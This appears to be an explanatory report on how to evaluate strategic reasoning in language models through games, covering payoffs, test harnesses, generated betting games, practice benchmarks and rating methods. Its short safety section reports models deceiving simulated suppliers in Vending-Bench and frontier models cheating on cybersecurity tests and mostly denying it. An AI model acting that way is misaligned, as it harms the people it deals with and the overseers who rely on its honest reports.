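# Evaluating strategic reasoning in large language models: combining outcome scores with assessment of the reasoning process

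## What is measured: results, moves and reasoning

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. To find out how well these models reason about other agents, researchers have them play games such as tic-tac-toe, chess, poker and simulated haggling against each other, older game programs and people. Games are convenient for this because they have rules, a score and an opponent with its own aims.

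These evaluations aim to measure strategic reasoning, which means choosing an action by working out what other agents know, want and will do. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) gave a similar, early definition for language models and split the ability into search, values and beliefs. For example, a program that haggles with a vendor has to search through the offers it could make and where each might lead. It has to know what the goods are worth to itself and to the vendor. Since the vendor won't reveal what the goods are worth to them, the program has to form a belief about it from what the vendor does.

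Strategic reasoning differs from solving a fixed puzzle. A sudoku has one solution, which doesn't change while the solver thinks, but the right bid in a sealed auction depends on what the other bidders will offer, and they face the same problem. *LLM as a Mastermind* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction, defining strategic reasoning as the ability to anticipate and influence what others do, which static problem-solving doesn't require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Game Theory* gives an example from Shakespeare, in which Henry V kills his French prisoners at Agincourt because they might free themselves and threaten his position. That reason treats the prisoners as a hazard, like bad weather. A game theorist could have given him a strategic reason as well, since both armies were watching and would act on what they saw.

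### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

In game theory, a player's payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, one player gains whatever the other loses. Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even keeps both coins if they match; otherwise Odd does. Each cell below gives Even's payoff, then Odd's.

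| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

Suppose Odd shows heads 60% of the time. Even earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 coins a round by showing heads and loses 0.2 by showing tails. Heads is therefore Even's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the others. But if Odd notices, Odd will switch to tails, and Even will want to follow. Whatever pair of fixed choices they make, one player can gain by switching. If both flip fairly, neither can. A strategy that picks among actions at random, with set probabilities, is a mixed strategy. A set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own is a Nash equilibrium.

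Even this toy game is hard to evaluate. At equilibrium, heads and tails earn the same on average, so an evaluator can't judge a single choice and has to look at the frequencies over many rounds. Equilibrium play also doesn't exploit a biased opponent. A fair flipper averages zero against the 60% player, while a player who always shows heads averages 0.2 a round. A model that departs from equilibrium may therefore be making a mistake, or it may have spotted a weakness.

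In a general-sum game, the players' total payoff can grow or shrink. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had models play the best-known one, the prisoner's dilemma, in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in a single round. It leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated, so recording who won is not much use when a match ends 1–1.

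When the game is repeated, theory still predicts defection throughout if everyone knows which round is the last, but players who don't know can sensibly cooperate. The models in this study played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and they cooperated about nine times in ten. In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared that rate with the prediction for a known ending, but they later withdrew the comparison because it didn't fit the game the models had played.

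Many games also hide something. In Kuhn poker, a miniature with a deck of Jack, Queen and King, each player puts in one chip, sees one card and may bet one chip more. A good decision there is one that is good given what the player could see. Zhang and colleagues build this into their formal definition, which describes a game by six things:

- the players
- the actions
- the histories, meaning the sequences of actions so far
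- the finished histories
- a payoff for each player at each finished history
- the information states, which group the histories that a player cannot tell apart

A player aims to choose the strategy sᵢ that maximizes E[uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)], where uᵢ is the player's payoff, s₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies, and the expectation E is based on the player's beliefs about those strategies. This definition does not include the reasoning behind a move, so an evaluator who wants to score that reasoning has to collect it separately.

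### How a language model plays

The harness is the software that shows the model the game, reads its move, enforces the rules and records the model's moves and reasoning. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) describes a harness built on OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's open-source collection of games, and prints one of its Kuhn poker prompts in full. The prompt gives the model's card (a Jack), the betting so far, the size of the pot and two numbered actions, check and bet. The model has to reply in a fixed format with two fields, its reasoning and then its action. The reasoning comes first because reasoning written after a choice can simply be a justification for it. The same prompt also contains an instruction to reply only with 0 or 1, so a model that takes this literally might leave out its reasoning. The harness then extracts the action number, checks that the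 move is legal, applies it and logs both fields. The text in the reasoning field is a reasoning trace, which is what the evaluator can see of what a model writes while deciding.

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests models on computer-generated betting games that are very unlikely to appear in any training data. The model gets the rulebook once, at the start. At each turn it gets what a player in that seat could have observed, plus a list of legal actions. If the harness can't parse the reply, it plays a random legal move, which happened in at most 0.33% of moves. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 177,047 decisions from 6,403 games, with the game state, trace and action for each one.

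A careless test harness can corrupt all of these measurements without anyone noticing. In the study by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, a cap of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) on each reply caused some models to return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. This invalidated the whole published profile of one model, Kimi K2, and in a word-matching game 35.7% of the recorded moves were these substitutes. A table of results doesn't distinguish them from real moves. The two researchers corrected their paper using the raw transcripts.

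A reliable log lets an evaluator compute an outcome score, such as wins, points or money, which depends only on how matches end. The evaluator can also assign process scores, which rate how the model reached a decision, based on its steps, predictions, behaviour or written reasoning. Scores for single moves fall between the two, because they can exclude the luck in a match's result but still measure only what the model did.

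### Sound reasoning and good results

These scores can disagree. In poker, for example, suppose a player holds two hearts, two more are on the table, and one card is still to come. Another heart wins the hand and any other card loses it. Nine of the 46 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance of winning is a little under 20%. The pot holds 100 chips, staying in costs 20, and there will be no more betting. On average, staying in earns (9 × 100 − 37 × 20) / 46, or about 3.5 chips. If it cost 60, staying in would lose about 29 chips on average.

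| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | The model counts nine hearts, works out that 20 chips is a fair price, calls, and a heart comes. | The model makes the same count and the same call, and a club comes. |
| **Unsound reasoning** | The model pays 60 chips because "a heart is due", and a heart comes. | The model pays 60 chips for the same reason, and a club comes. |

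The sound call loses about four times in five, so luck alone puts many good decisions in the top right cell and some bad ones in the bottom left. Luck also averages out slowly. The result of the 20-chip call has a standard deviation of about 48 chips, so a player would need to make about 750 such calls before the expected average profit was two standard errors above zero. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* lists the luck of the deal among the things models must overcome in Google's poker benchmark.

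Weak opponents can also make results a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. A model that bets on every worthless hand will do very well against an opponent who folds too often, and its record will look like the result of insight. A model that knows nothing about its opponent may reasonably bluff now and then, at a rate no competent player could exploit, and still lose chips because the opponent calls every bet. If it goes on bluffing for a hundred hands, the decision is no longer reasonable. As Li and colleagues point out, rankings from tournaments among language models depend on which models are in the pool. Rating methods can partly adjust for opponents' strength.

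The table leaves out a further case, in which the model pays the fair price of 20 chips but does so because it thinks a heart is due. The move is right, but the reasoning is unsound. A score for single moves gives it full marks. Only the trace can reveal the error, provided that it reflects what actually produced the move, which must be tested separately.

In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) argue that a strong chess move doesn't show that the player compared alternatives or looked ahead. Of the 84 recent chess studies they mapped, covering people, engines and language models, 63 deal with choosing a move and only 17 with strategic planning. They cite two experiments on neural networks. In one, a network reached grandmaster-level play with no explicit search. In the other, researchers looked inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero and could read off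 the best move two turns ahead, and the activity linked to future moves was helping to cause the current one. Wins alone wouldn't distinguish the two networks. Ciancarini and Pareschi add that a system that loses whole games may still judge single positions well.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result, even when they try. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the thinking behind a set of medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the cases were otherwise identical. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. It therefore seems wise not to tell people grading a model's reasoning who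 won. But Baron and Hershey also note that a bad result is fair evidence of a bad decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't. Evaluators of language models often lack such information, because a reasoning trace may leave out a good deal.

### The 2024 survey

In this field, the question of how to combine these measurements goes back to an April 2024 survey by Zhang and colleagues. They first review outcome measures, namely win rates, survival rates, rewards, and rating systems that allow comparison across games. They then cover quantitative measures of the reasoning process. One benchmark they describe measures how accurately a model analyses its opponents' moves when information is incomplete, and another study measures how precisely a model predicts other players' actions. They also call for qualitative evaluation of capabilities such as deception, cooperation and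 discernment. In poker or Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, they consider the ability to bluff or cooperate well as informative as the final result.

Zhang and colleagues hold that a full picture needs all of these measures, but they also see that this makes a unified benchmark harder to design. The field has no such benchmarks, they say, and researchers keep building custom tests for new scenarios, so nobody can compare methods directly. A unified benchmark would have to cover both the result and the reasoning, with numbers and with judgement. They don't explain why this is hard, but each measure has different requirements. Any game with a winner yields a win rate. Scoring predictions requires a harness that prompts the model for predictions, and assessing deception requires a game in which lying is possible and somebody to judge it. Each added measure rules out some games, and the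 resulting numbers have no common unit.

The survey bases this argument on a reading of the literature and has no experiment in which a combined assessment predicted anything better than win rate alone. But *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) later made the same complaint, finding that most evaluations of strategic decision-making still overlook how deeply a model reasons and fail to reveal the mechanisms behind its behaviour.

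"Process" and "qualitative" mean different things. "Process" refers to how the model reached its decision, as opposed to how the match ended. "Qualitative" refers to the form of the assessment, which is a description or judgement rather than a count or measurement. For example, the share of an opponent's moves that a model predicts correctly is a quantitative measure of process, while a written verdict that a negotiation ended in a lopsided deal is a qualitative assessment of the outcome. Turning a judgement into a number doesn't make it deeper. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues sort traces by looking for words such as "opponent" or "block", which produces percentages but gives little evidence of whether the model understood its opponent.

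### Why it matters for safety

A win rate doesn't show whether a model won by planning, by luck, by deceiving someone or by breaking the rules, which is mostly what people need to know before trusting it with real money or real negotiations. For *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, the company Andon Labs (2026) gave each of three models $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it could. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and also won three of the four games in which the models competed at the same location. None of the models colluded, but all of them deceived suppliers, which their final balances don't show. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories.

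Models may also break the rules of a game, and a harness that fails to catch the cheating will simply record a win. Models have cheated in tests on other kinds of task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

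## Choosing the games, the opponents and the playing conditions

The evaluator has to choose the games, the opponents, and the information, memory and computing resources available to the model. These choices can change a model's score by more than the gap between two good models.

### Famous games and fixed lists

In 2024 most benchmarks of this kind used a fixed list of games. GTBench has ten familiar games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Kuhn poker. GameBench has nine board, card and party games, chosen partly because little strategy advice for them exists online. TMGBench covers all 144 types of game in which two players have two choices each and neither player ranks any two outcomes equally. It presents these games through short stories.

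Famous games carry a risk of contamination, meaning that the test material may have been in the training data. Harold Kuhn published the solution to his miniature poker in 1950, so a model that bluffs at the right rate may have calculated that rate or memorized it. Using new positions from a famous game partly solves this problem. *Chess Puzzles*, a benchmark from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, consists of 100 program-generated positions that appear nowhere else. Each has a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. A model can't have memorized these answers, though it can still draw on the chess material in its training data.

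Fixed lists also saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer distinguish them. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Chen, 2026) reports results from SpireClimb, a benchmark built on a single-player card game in which the player fights up a tower while assembling a deck. The best models now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models were struggling to beat the game six months earlier.

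The easiest setting is therefore nearly saturated as a test, while the hardest still leaves room for improvement. *Amber Eye*, by a hobbyist who goes by 8e9f, describes a specialized program that won 90 of 100 runs at a very hard setting after about 13.8 million practice games. The program may not have played under quite the same conditions as the language models, but its result suggests that 20% is far below what is achievable.

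*CATArena* (2025) removes the score ceiling by having agents play repeated tournaments in four board and card games and revise their strategies between rounds. The standard rises as the agents improve, but each agent's score then depends on which other agents entered.

### Generating games from a seed

GENSTRAT, the system of computer-generated betting games, deals with both problems by producing new games on demand. It works as follows:

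1. The evaluator supplies a whole number, the seed, and some settings, including how often complicated features should appear. The seed fixes every random choice, so anyone with the same seed and settings can rebuild the same game.
2. The generator draws a plan of the game's phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and peeking at cards, along with the conditions that lead from one phase to another.
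3. It fills in the details, such as the ranks and suits in the deck, the size of the hands, who bets first and how hands score at the end.
4. It repairs combinations that make no sense, and writes the rulebook by joining up the text that belongs to each component.
5. It plays the game 2,000 times with random moves and checks the results.

The generator rejects a game if players make more than ten moves each on average, or if one seat wins more than 65% of the deals that have a winner. To screen out rules that have little or no effect on play, it also rejects a game if more than 40% of the conditions almost always or almost never hold, if more than 20% of the phases come up in fewer than 5% of deals, or if some branch can never occur. About one in six seeds passed (2,000 of 12,351).

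From these, Shadarevian and colleagues picked 50. They scored every game on six rough measures of difficulty, then repeatedly added the game farthest from all those already chosen. The benchmark therefore covers the whole range, including unusual games, so an average over the 50 doesn't represent the games the generator typically produces.

Seed 4643 gives a good idea of the results. The deck has eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Each player gets three cards and ten chips, and puts three chips in the pot. Some hands give a player a secret position, which lets them peek at one of the opponent's cards. After a round of betting, each player may peek at another card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Both then draw a card and bet again. At the end, players add up the ranks of their cards, subtract three points for each king and add three for a pair of jacks.

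A model that plays this game from its memory of poker will make mistakes. A king counts 13 − 3 = 10, no more than a ten, and a pair of jacks (25 points) beats a pair of queens (24). A model also has to read ahead in the rules to see that a player who risks a chip on the peek learns nothing they won't know a moment later. The draw follows the peek with no betting in between, and once both players have drawn, all eight cards are in their hands, so each can work out exactly what the other holds.

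### Five measures of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues then score each of the 50 games on five axes. They compute the scores by running simulations with simple programs, some of which move at random while others follow randomly drawn strategies. No language model takes part, so the difficulty scores don't depend on the results they are later used to explain. The right-hand column shows where seed 4643 falls among the 50 games.

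| Axis | What the simulations measure | Seed 4643 |
|---|---|---|
| State space | The number of distinct situations a player can face, on a logarithmic scale | 82nd percentile |
| Temporal contingency | How far the comparison between actions depends on later play and unseen cards | 88th |
| Opponent dependence | How far that comparison depends on who the opponent is | 44th |
| Private information | How much a simple search program gains by taking its own cards into account | 46th |
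| Precision | How much a player loses by choosing a neighbour of the best action, such as a slightly larger bet | 48th |

Temporal contingency turned out to matter most, and its definition takes a little work. Let Q(a, c) be a player's expected chip lead after action a in context c, where the context is everything the player can't be sure of: the unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later moves. If an evaluator tries every action in many contexts, the variance of Q splits into three parts:

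V_total = V_a + V_c + V_a×c

V_a is large when some actions are better than others on average. V_c is large when some contexts are good or bad whatever the player does, mostly because of the cards dealt. V_a×c, the interaction, is large when the context changes how the actions compare. Temporal contingency is the ratio V_a×c / V_total, averaged over the decisions in a game and both seats.

Suppose a player can bet or check, and two futures are equally likely.

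| | Future 1 | Future 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet** | +4 | −2 |
| **Check** | +1 | +1 |

Both actions average +1, so V_a is zero. V_c and V_a×c are both 2.25, and the ratio is 0.5. The player can't choose well without some idea of what comes next. If checking earned +2 and −4 instead, betting would be two chips better in either future. The ratio would then be zero, and the player wouldn't need foresight.

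Shadarevian and colleagues point out that the name slightly overstates what the formula measures. A high score can come from plain uncertainty as well as from a need to think ahead. For example, a game in which the player makes one guess about a hidden coin requires no planning, but it gets the maximum score of 1 because the right guess depends entirely on the coin.

Games with higher temporal contingency separate models more. The gap between the best and worst of the twelve models was 1.8 chips a game on the third of games with the lowest temporal contingency, 3.0 on the middle third and 5.0 on the highest. Some of that increase comes from higher stakes. On the eight hardest games, ranked by a composite of all five axes, the gap was 1.7 times as wide as on the full set, but only 1.35 times as wide after Shadarevian and colleagues adjusted for how much each game's payoffs vary. They fitted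 the composite's weights to the models' results, which favours a wide gap, but a check with weights from a separate half of the games gave a similar figure.

Opponent dependence is the axis closest to strategic reasoning as this field defines it, but these games show little of it. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by knowing which simulated opponent it faced, compared with playing the action that does best on average against all of them. In every game the gain was within 0.05 standard deviations of zero. This may understate the possible gain, because the simulated opponents follow random strategies, which probably resemble each other more than real players do. Still, a high rank on these games is better evidence of planning under uncertainty than of understanding a particular opponent.

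### Whether a ranking carries over to new games

The ranking is useful only if it also holds on other games. Shadarevian and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They predicted the models' strengths on ten newly generated betting games before any match, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results. On ten generated games without betting, the correlation was 0.83.

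They then used the same engine to build six different games, which ten models played: three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. The models ranked in much the same order in each game as on the benchmark, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.88. Pooling the six games gave a correlation of 0.95, but this is higher partly because averaging reduces noise, so the lower range is a better guide for predicting results in one particular market.

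The benchmark predicted the order of the models on the new games even after Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for general ability. They measured general ability by standing on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes on their chat replies. The partial correlation was 0.90, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00. The benchmark clearly adds something beyond LMArena, but how much is uncertain. It's also easier to reproduce an order that runs from very weak to very strong models than to rank the few at the top, whose ratings overlap.

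The same data are also relevant to contamination. If the ranking came from memorized poker theory, it should appear most strongly in games that resemble published miniatures such as Kuhn poker. Shadarevian and colleagues found that it didn't, after controlling for the five axes. A new game rules out a memorized solution but not general knowledge of cards and betting. The researchers want to allow such knowledge because they hope to measure its use in a new setting.

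### The opponents

The usual opponent is another language model, which is cheap and produces varied play. But when the model being tested loses, it's hard to say whether it misjudged its opponent or miscalculated. With a fixed program as the opponent, evaluators can separate these two errors because they know exactly what the program will do and can decide whether to tell the model.

Shadarevian and colleagues ran this experiment on 20 of their games. Three language models wrote complete strategies as programs. Five models played against these programs with the opponent's strategy appended to the rulebook, and three of the five also played the same deals without seeing the strategy. The models played 520 pairs of deals, taking both seats in each pair. The analysis excluded matches between a model and its own programs.

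Knowing the strategy improved a model's result by 0.72 chips a game (95% interval 0.19 to 1.30). Models rated one chip higher in the main tournament also did roughly one chip better against the programs, so the ranking isn't specific to matches between language models.

For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could compute the best and worst possible responses to each program. They scored the models' play from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The scores are given here with 95% intervals.

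| Model | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 1.02 (0.82 to 1.28) | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.90) |
| claude-sonnet-4.6 | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.25) | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.84) |
| llama-3.3-70b | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.72) | 0.53 (0.24 to 0.79) |

Scores just above 1 are sampling error. When told the opponent's strategy, the two stronger models came close to the best response, so they can do the calculation. Without that information, they had to guess how the opponent would play and fell short by 0.2 to 0.3. Any player would lose something in that condition, since a single deal reveals very little about an opponent. Llama-3.3-70b, an older open model, scored the same in both conditions. It seems to have trouble with the calculation itself, so better beliefs about its opponent wouldn't help much, though the interval for the hidden-strategy condition is too wide to be sure.

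An evaluator can also use an opponent that plays a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can expect to earn more than the value of the game against such an opponent, so if a model earns less, the shortfall comes from its own mistakes or from luck. But matches against this opponent don't measure how well a model exploits weaknesses, and good models all get about the same score. When ten models played against an equilibrium opponent in the 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues had solved, the five strongest broke even. The remaining games include most of the hardest ones, which are too large to solve exactly on one machine, so evaluators can only rank models on them through matches between the models.

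### Thinking budget

Developers let users set a model's reasoning budget, which is how much it thinks before it answers, so a ranking of models at different settings partly reflects their budgets. Shadarevian and colleagues took four model families (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and had a low-effort and a high-effort version of each play the same deals against the same opponents. Only the budget differed within each of the 260 pairs, so they could attribute the difference in chips to the budget.

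The high-effort version did better in all four families. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, 0.53 chips a game, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the least, 0.06. Only the largest gain was statistically significant, but with about 65 pairs per family and this much luck in the cards, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect in the other three. About 0.1 chips separate the top model from the fourth in the main tournament, so a ranking should state the budget next to each model's name.

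### Single deals, repeated play and memory

In GENSTRAT, every match is a single deal, and models keep no memory of earlier matches. This prevents earlier matches from affecting later results, but it leaves out most of what people do when they face the same opponent again. Testing whether a model learns about an opponent requires long runs of games, and the evaluator has to decide what information the model may keep from one game to the next.

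Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is the most thorough attempt so far. Earthborne Rangers is a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness, and the benchmark covers its first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. The game has no rival player, so the benchmark tests planning and learning but not reasoning about other agents. A model plays ten times, with the first eight playthroughs for practice. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two. The model has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a map. It also keeps a folder of notes, because its working memory is too short for the whole run.

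Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. The leading models of the time did poorly and showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. Much of the problem was fatigue, the game's form of damage, which removes cards from the player's deck until the day ends. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and random play results in 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. The models also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score.

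Epoch AI then gave the models a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggested that the models were bad at using good lessons as well as writing them down. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

These conclusions held for less than half a year. Epoch AI reported in its *EBR-bench update* of October 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had used the card too, and Epoch AI accepts that this is a legitimate way to play. It now bans the card because it wants to measure how well a model learns the whole game. Both positions are reasonable, since finding the card is a real discovery, but using it makes fatigue and travel, which the benchmark is meant to test, largely irrelevant. The ban made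 no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models that Epoch AI checked.

To separate learning from initial ability, Epoch AI also gives models only two playthroughs, both scored, and subtracts that result from the ten-playthrough score. In July, the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. More recently, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* described Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

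The comparison with people is rough. Thirteen people completed Epoch AI's study, and their learning score is the difference between their last two playthroughs and their first two. They knew that the first ones wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard in them, which would make their improvement look bigger, though Epoch AI found no sign in the records that anyone deliberately played the early games badly.

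### What the harness keeps

Memory settings can change how models rank. When a run grows too long, the software replaces older text with a summary, which is called compaction. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction at about 90% of the longest text each model can handle. At the lower limit, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower, a relative shift of about 25 points. Epoch AI now uses 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series, so each model runs in close to its best conditions, but the conditions are not identical.

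In July, an outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing the models to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers good note-keeping part of the ability it wants to measure. The auditor's objection still has some merit, since a low score under these rules may reflect poor note-keeping rather than an inability to learn.

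The difference is even larger for GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the same model scored 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own harness. That harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, so the model doesn't have to work everything out again. Someone who saw only the lower score would conclude that the model is unable to solve more than a third of the puzzles in the benchmark.

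### Wrong rules and unreadable answers

The rulebook and software of a generated game may disagree. After their tournament, Shadarevian and colleagues found one serious bug in the engine. They also found that some rulebooks omit details, such as whether a prize card is random, and that 12 misstate when a hidden cost is deducted from a player's chips. When they corrected the text and the engine and replayed matches, no model moved by more than one rank. They argue that such errors affect both seats equally, but a model that happens to guess a missing rule correctly would still benefit.

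Implementations of established games can also contain bugs. Generality Labs found one in Epoch AI's version of Earthborne Rangers, and Epoch AI fixed it in late August, after publishing results.

The harness also needs a rule for handling unusable answers. In GENSTRAT, it first tries to repair small formatting mistakes. It lowers oversized bets to the maximum and replaces unreadable ones with a random legal amount, so a misplaced bracket can put a player's whole stack at risk. Random moves don't look like a strategy, unlike the fixed substitutes that spoiled the results of Pechon-Elkins and Chun, but they make a formatting problem look like bad play. An evaluator should therefore report how often each model's moves are replaced this way.

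Unfinished matches are harder to handle. Shadarevian and colleagues removed time-outs and other failed matches, together with the other half of each pair. This can bias the ratings if failures aren't random. If a model tends to run out of time on its most difficult deals, removing those deals from its record would make its rating too high.

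## Scoring match results

The simplest outcome score is the win rate, which usually counts a draw as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / matches

Scoring match results suits games such as chess, where players care only about the result, and it works best when every model faces the same opponents. The scores are imprecise in small samples. If a model wins 60 of 100 matches, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 50% to 70%, so 100 matches barely distinguish it from a model that is no better than its opponent.

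Win rate also doesn't measure how much a player wins. If the aim is to earn chips or money, a better score is the payoff margin, which is a player's payoff minus the opponent's, averaged over matches. In GENSTRAT's betting games, a player who takes three chips from the opponent has a margin of six, because one player is three chips up and the other is three down. But a few very large pots can dominate an average margin, and a chip in one game isn't worth the same as a chip in another.

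Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, wanted one scale for ten different games and introduced the normalized relative advantage:

NRA = (Sᵢ − Sₒ) / (Sᵢ + Sₒ)

Sᵢ is the model's total score over a set of matches, and Sₒ is its opponent's. Each pairing played 50 matches, with each side moving first in 25. In zero-sum games a win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the two totals add up to the number of matches, and NRA is twice the win rate minus one, counting a draw as half a win. A model that wins 60% of its matches and loses the rest gets 0.2.

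In the other games, S is the total reward, and the formula loses important information about how much the players earn. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate and two who always defect both get an NRA of 0, although the cooperators earn three times as much. NRA is now mainly of historical interest, and the two large systems of 2026 described below use ratings instead.

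### Ratings

Winning 45% of matches against strong opponents may be a better result than winning 60% against weak ones. Rating methods deal with this by estimating the strength of all the players together. The best known is Elo, which comes from chess. If players i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. After each match, a player's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where K controls how much ratings change. With K = 20, a player with a 64% expected score gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 12.8 for a defeat.

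Updating ratings after every match makes sense for people, who improve and decline. It also makes the final ratings depend on the order of the matches, which is undesirable when the players are fixed versions of language models. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 models play round-robin tournaments in five board games. To reduce this effect, they shuffled the match order and averaged the ratings over three tournaments.

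The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by fitting all the results at once. It gives each player a positive strength γ, with

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Setting R = 400 log₁₀ γ turns the Bradley-Terry formula into the Elo formula, which is why many leaderboards report Bradley-Terry strengths as "Elo". As *Deviation Ratings* (2025) explains, fitting Elo to a full set of results is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Fitting all the results at once is usually the better choice for models that don't change between matches.

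Shadarevian and colleagues use the same idea for GENSTRAT but replace wins with chip margins:

margin = αᵢ − αⱼ + noise, with all the α adding up to zero

Here α is a model's strength in chips per game. Suppose A beats B by an average of 1 chip, B beats C by 2 and A beats C by 3. The strengths are then +1.33 for A, +0.33 for B and −1.67 for C. Real results rarely fit exactly, so the regression chooses the strengths that minimize the total squared error. It can also use common opponents to compare two models that never played each other.

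Only the differences between strengths are meaningful, because zero is the average strength of the models that took part. GPT-5.4's strength was +0.86 among the nine models that played in spring 2026, +0.64 after three more joined, and +0.41 when the researchers left out the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its lead over Qwen 3.5 was about 1.2 chips in all three fits.

### Luck, sample size and paired deals

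Suppose one model has an edge of 0.5 chips a deal over another, and the result of a single deal has a standard deviation of 6 chips. After n deals, the 95% interval for the average extends 1.96 × 6/√n chips to each side. It just excludes zero when

n = (1.96 × 6 / 0.5)² ≈ 553 deals

That number is based on an observed average of exactly 0.5 chips. If the true edge is 0.5, the observed average will fall below it about half the time, and the evaluator will then fail to detect the difference. The evaluator needs about 1,130 deals for an 80% chance of detecting it. For an edge of 0.1 chips, even the simpler calculation gives about 13,800 deals.

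Paired deals reduce the number of deals needed to compare two models. The harness deals the same cards twice and swaps the seats, so each model plays both hands. Suppose the first seat has much better cards, and Model A wins 9 chips from that seat, then loses 8 playing the other hand. Each result on its own is mostly luck, but the average, 0.5 chips in A's favour, is a fair measure of how much better A played those cards. Luck doesn't cancel out completely, because the two deals can develop differently once the players make different choices.

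If the average of a pair has a standard deviation of 3 chips, half that of a single deal, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 × 3 / 0.5)² ≈ 138 pairs

This comes to 276 deals, half as many as before. The number falls by half rather than three quarters because each pair takes two deals. Averaging two unrelated deals would already reduce the deviation from 6 chips to about 4.2.

Shadarevian and colleagues calculate their intervals with a bootstrap. They draw pairs at random from the tournament, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have as many pairs as the original data. They then refit the strengths. They do this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

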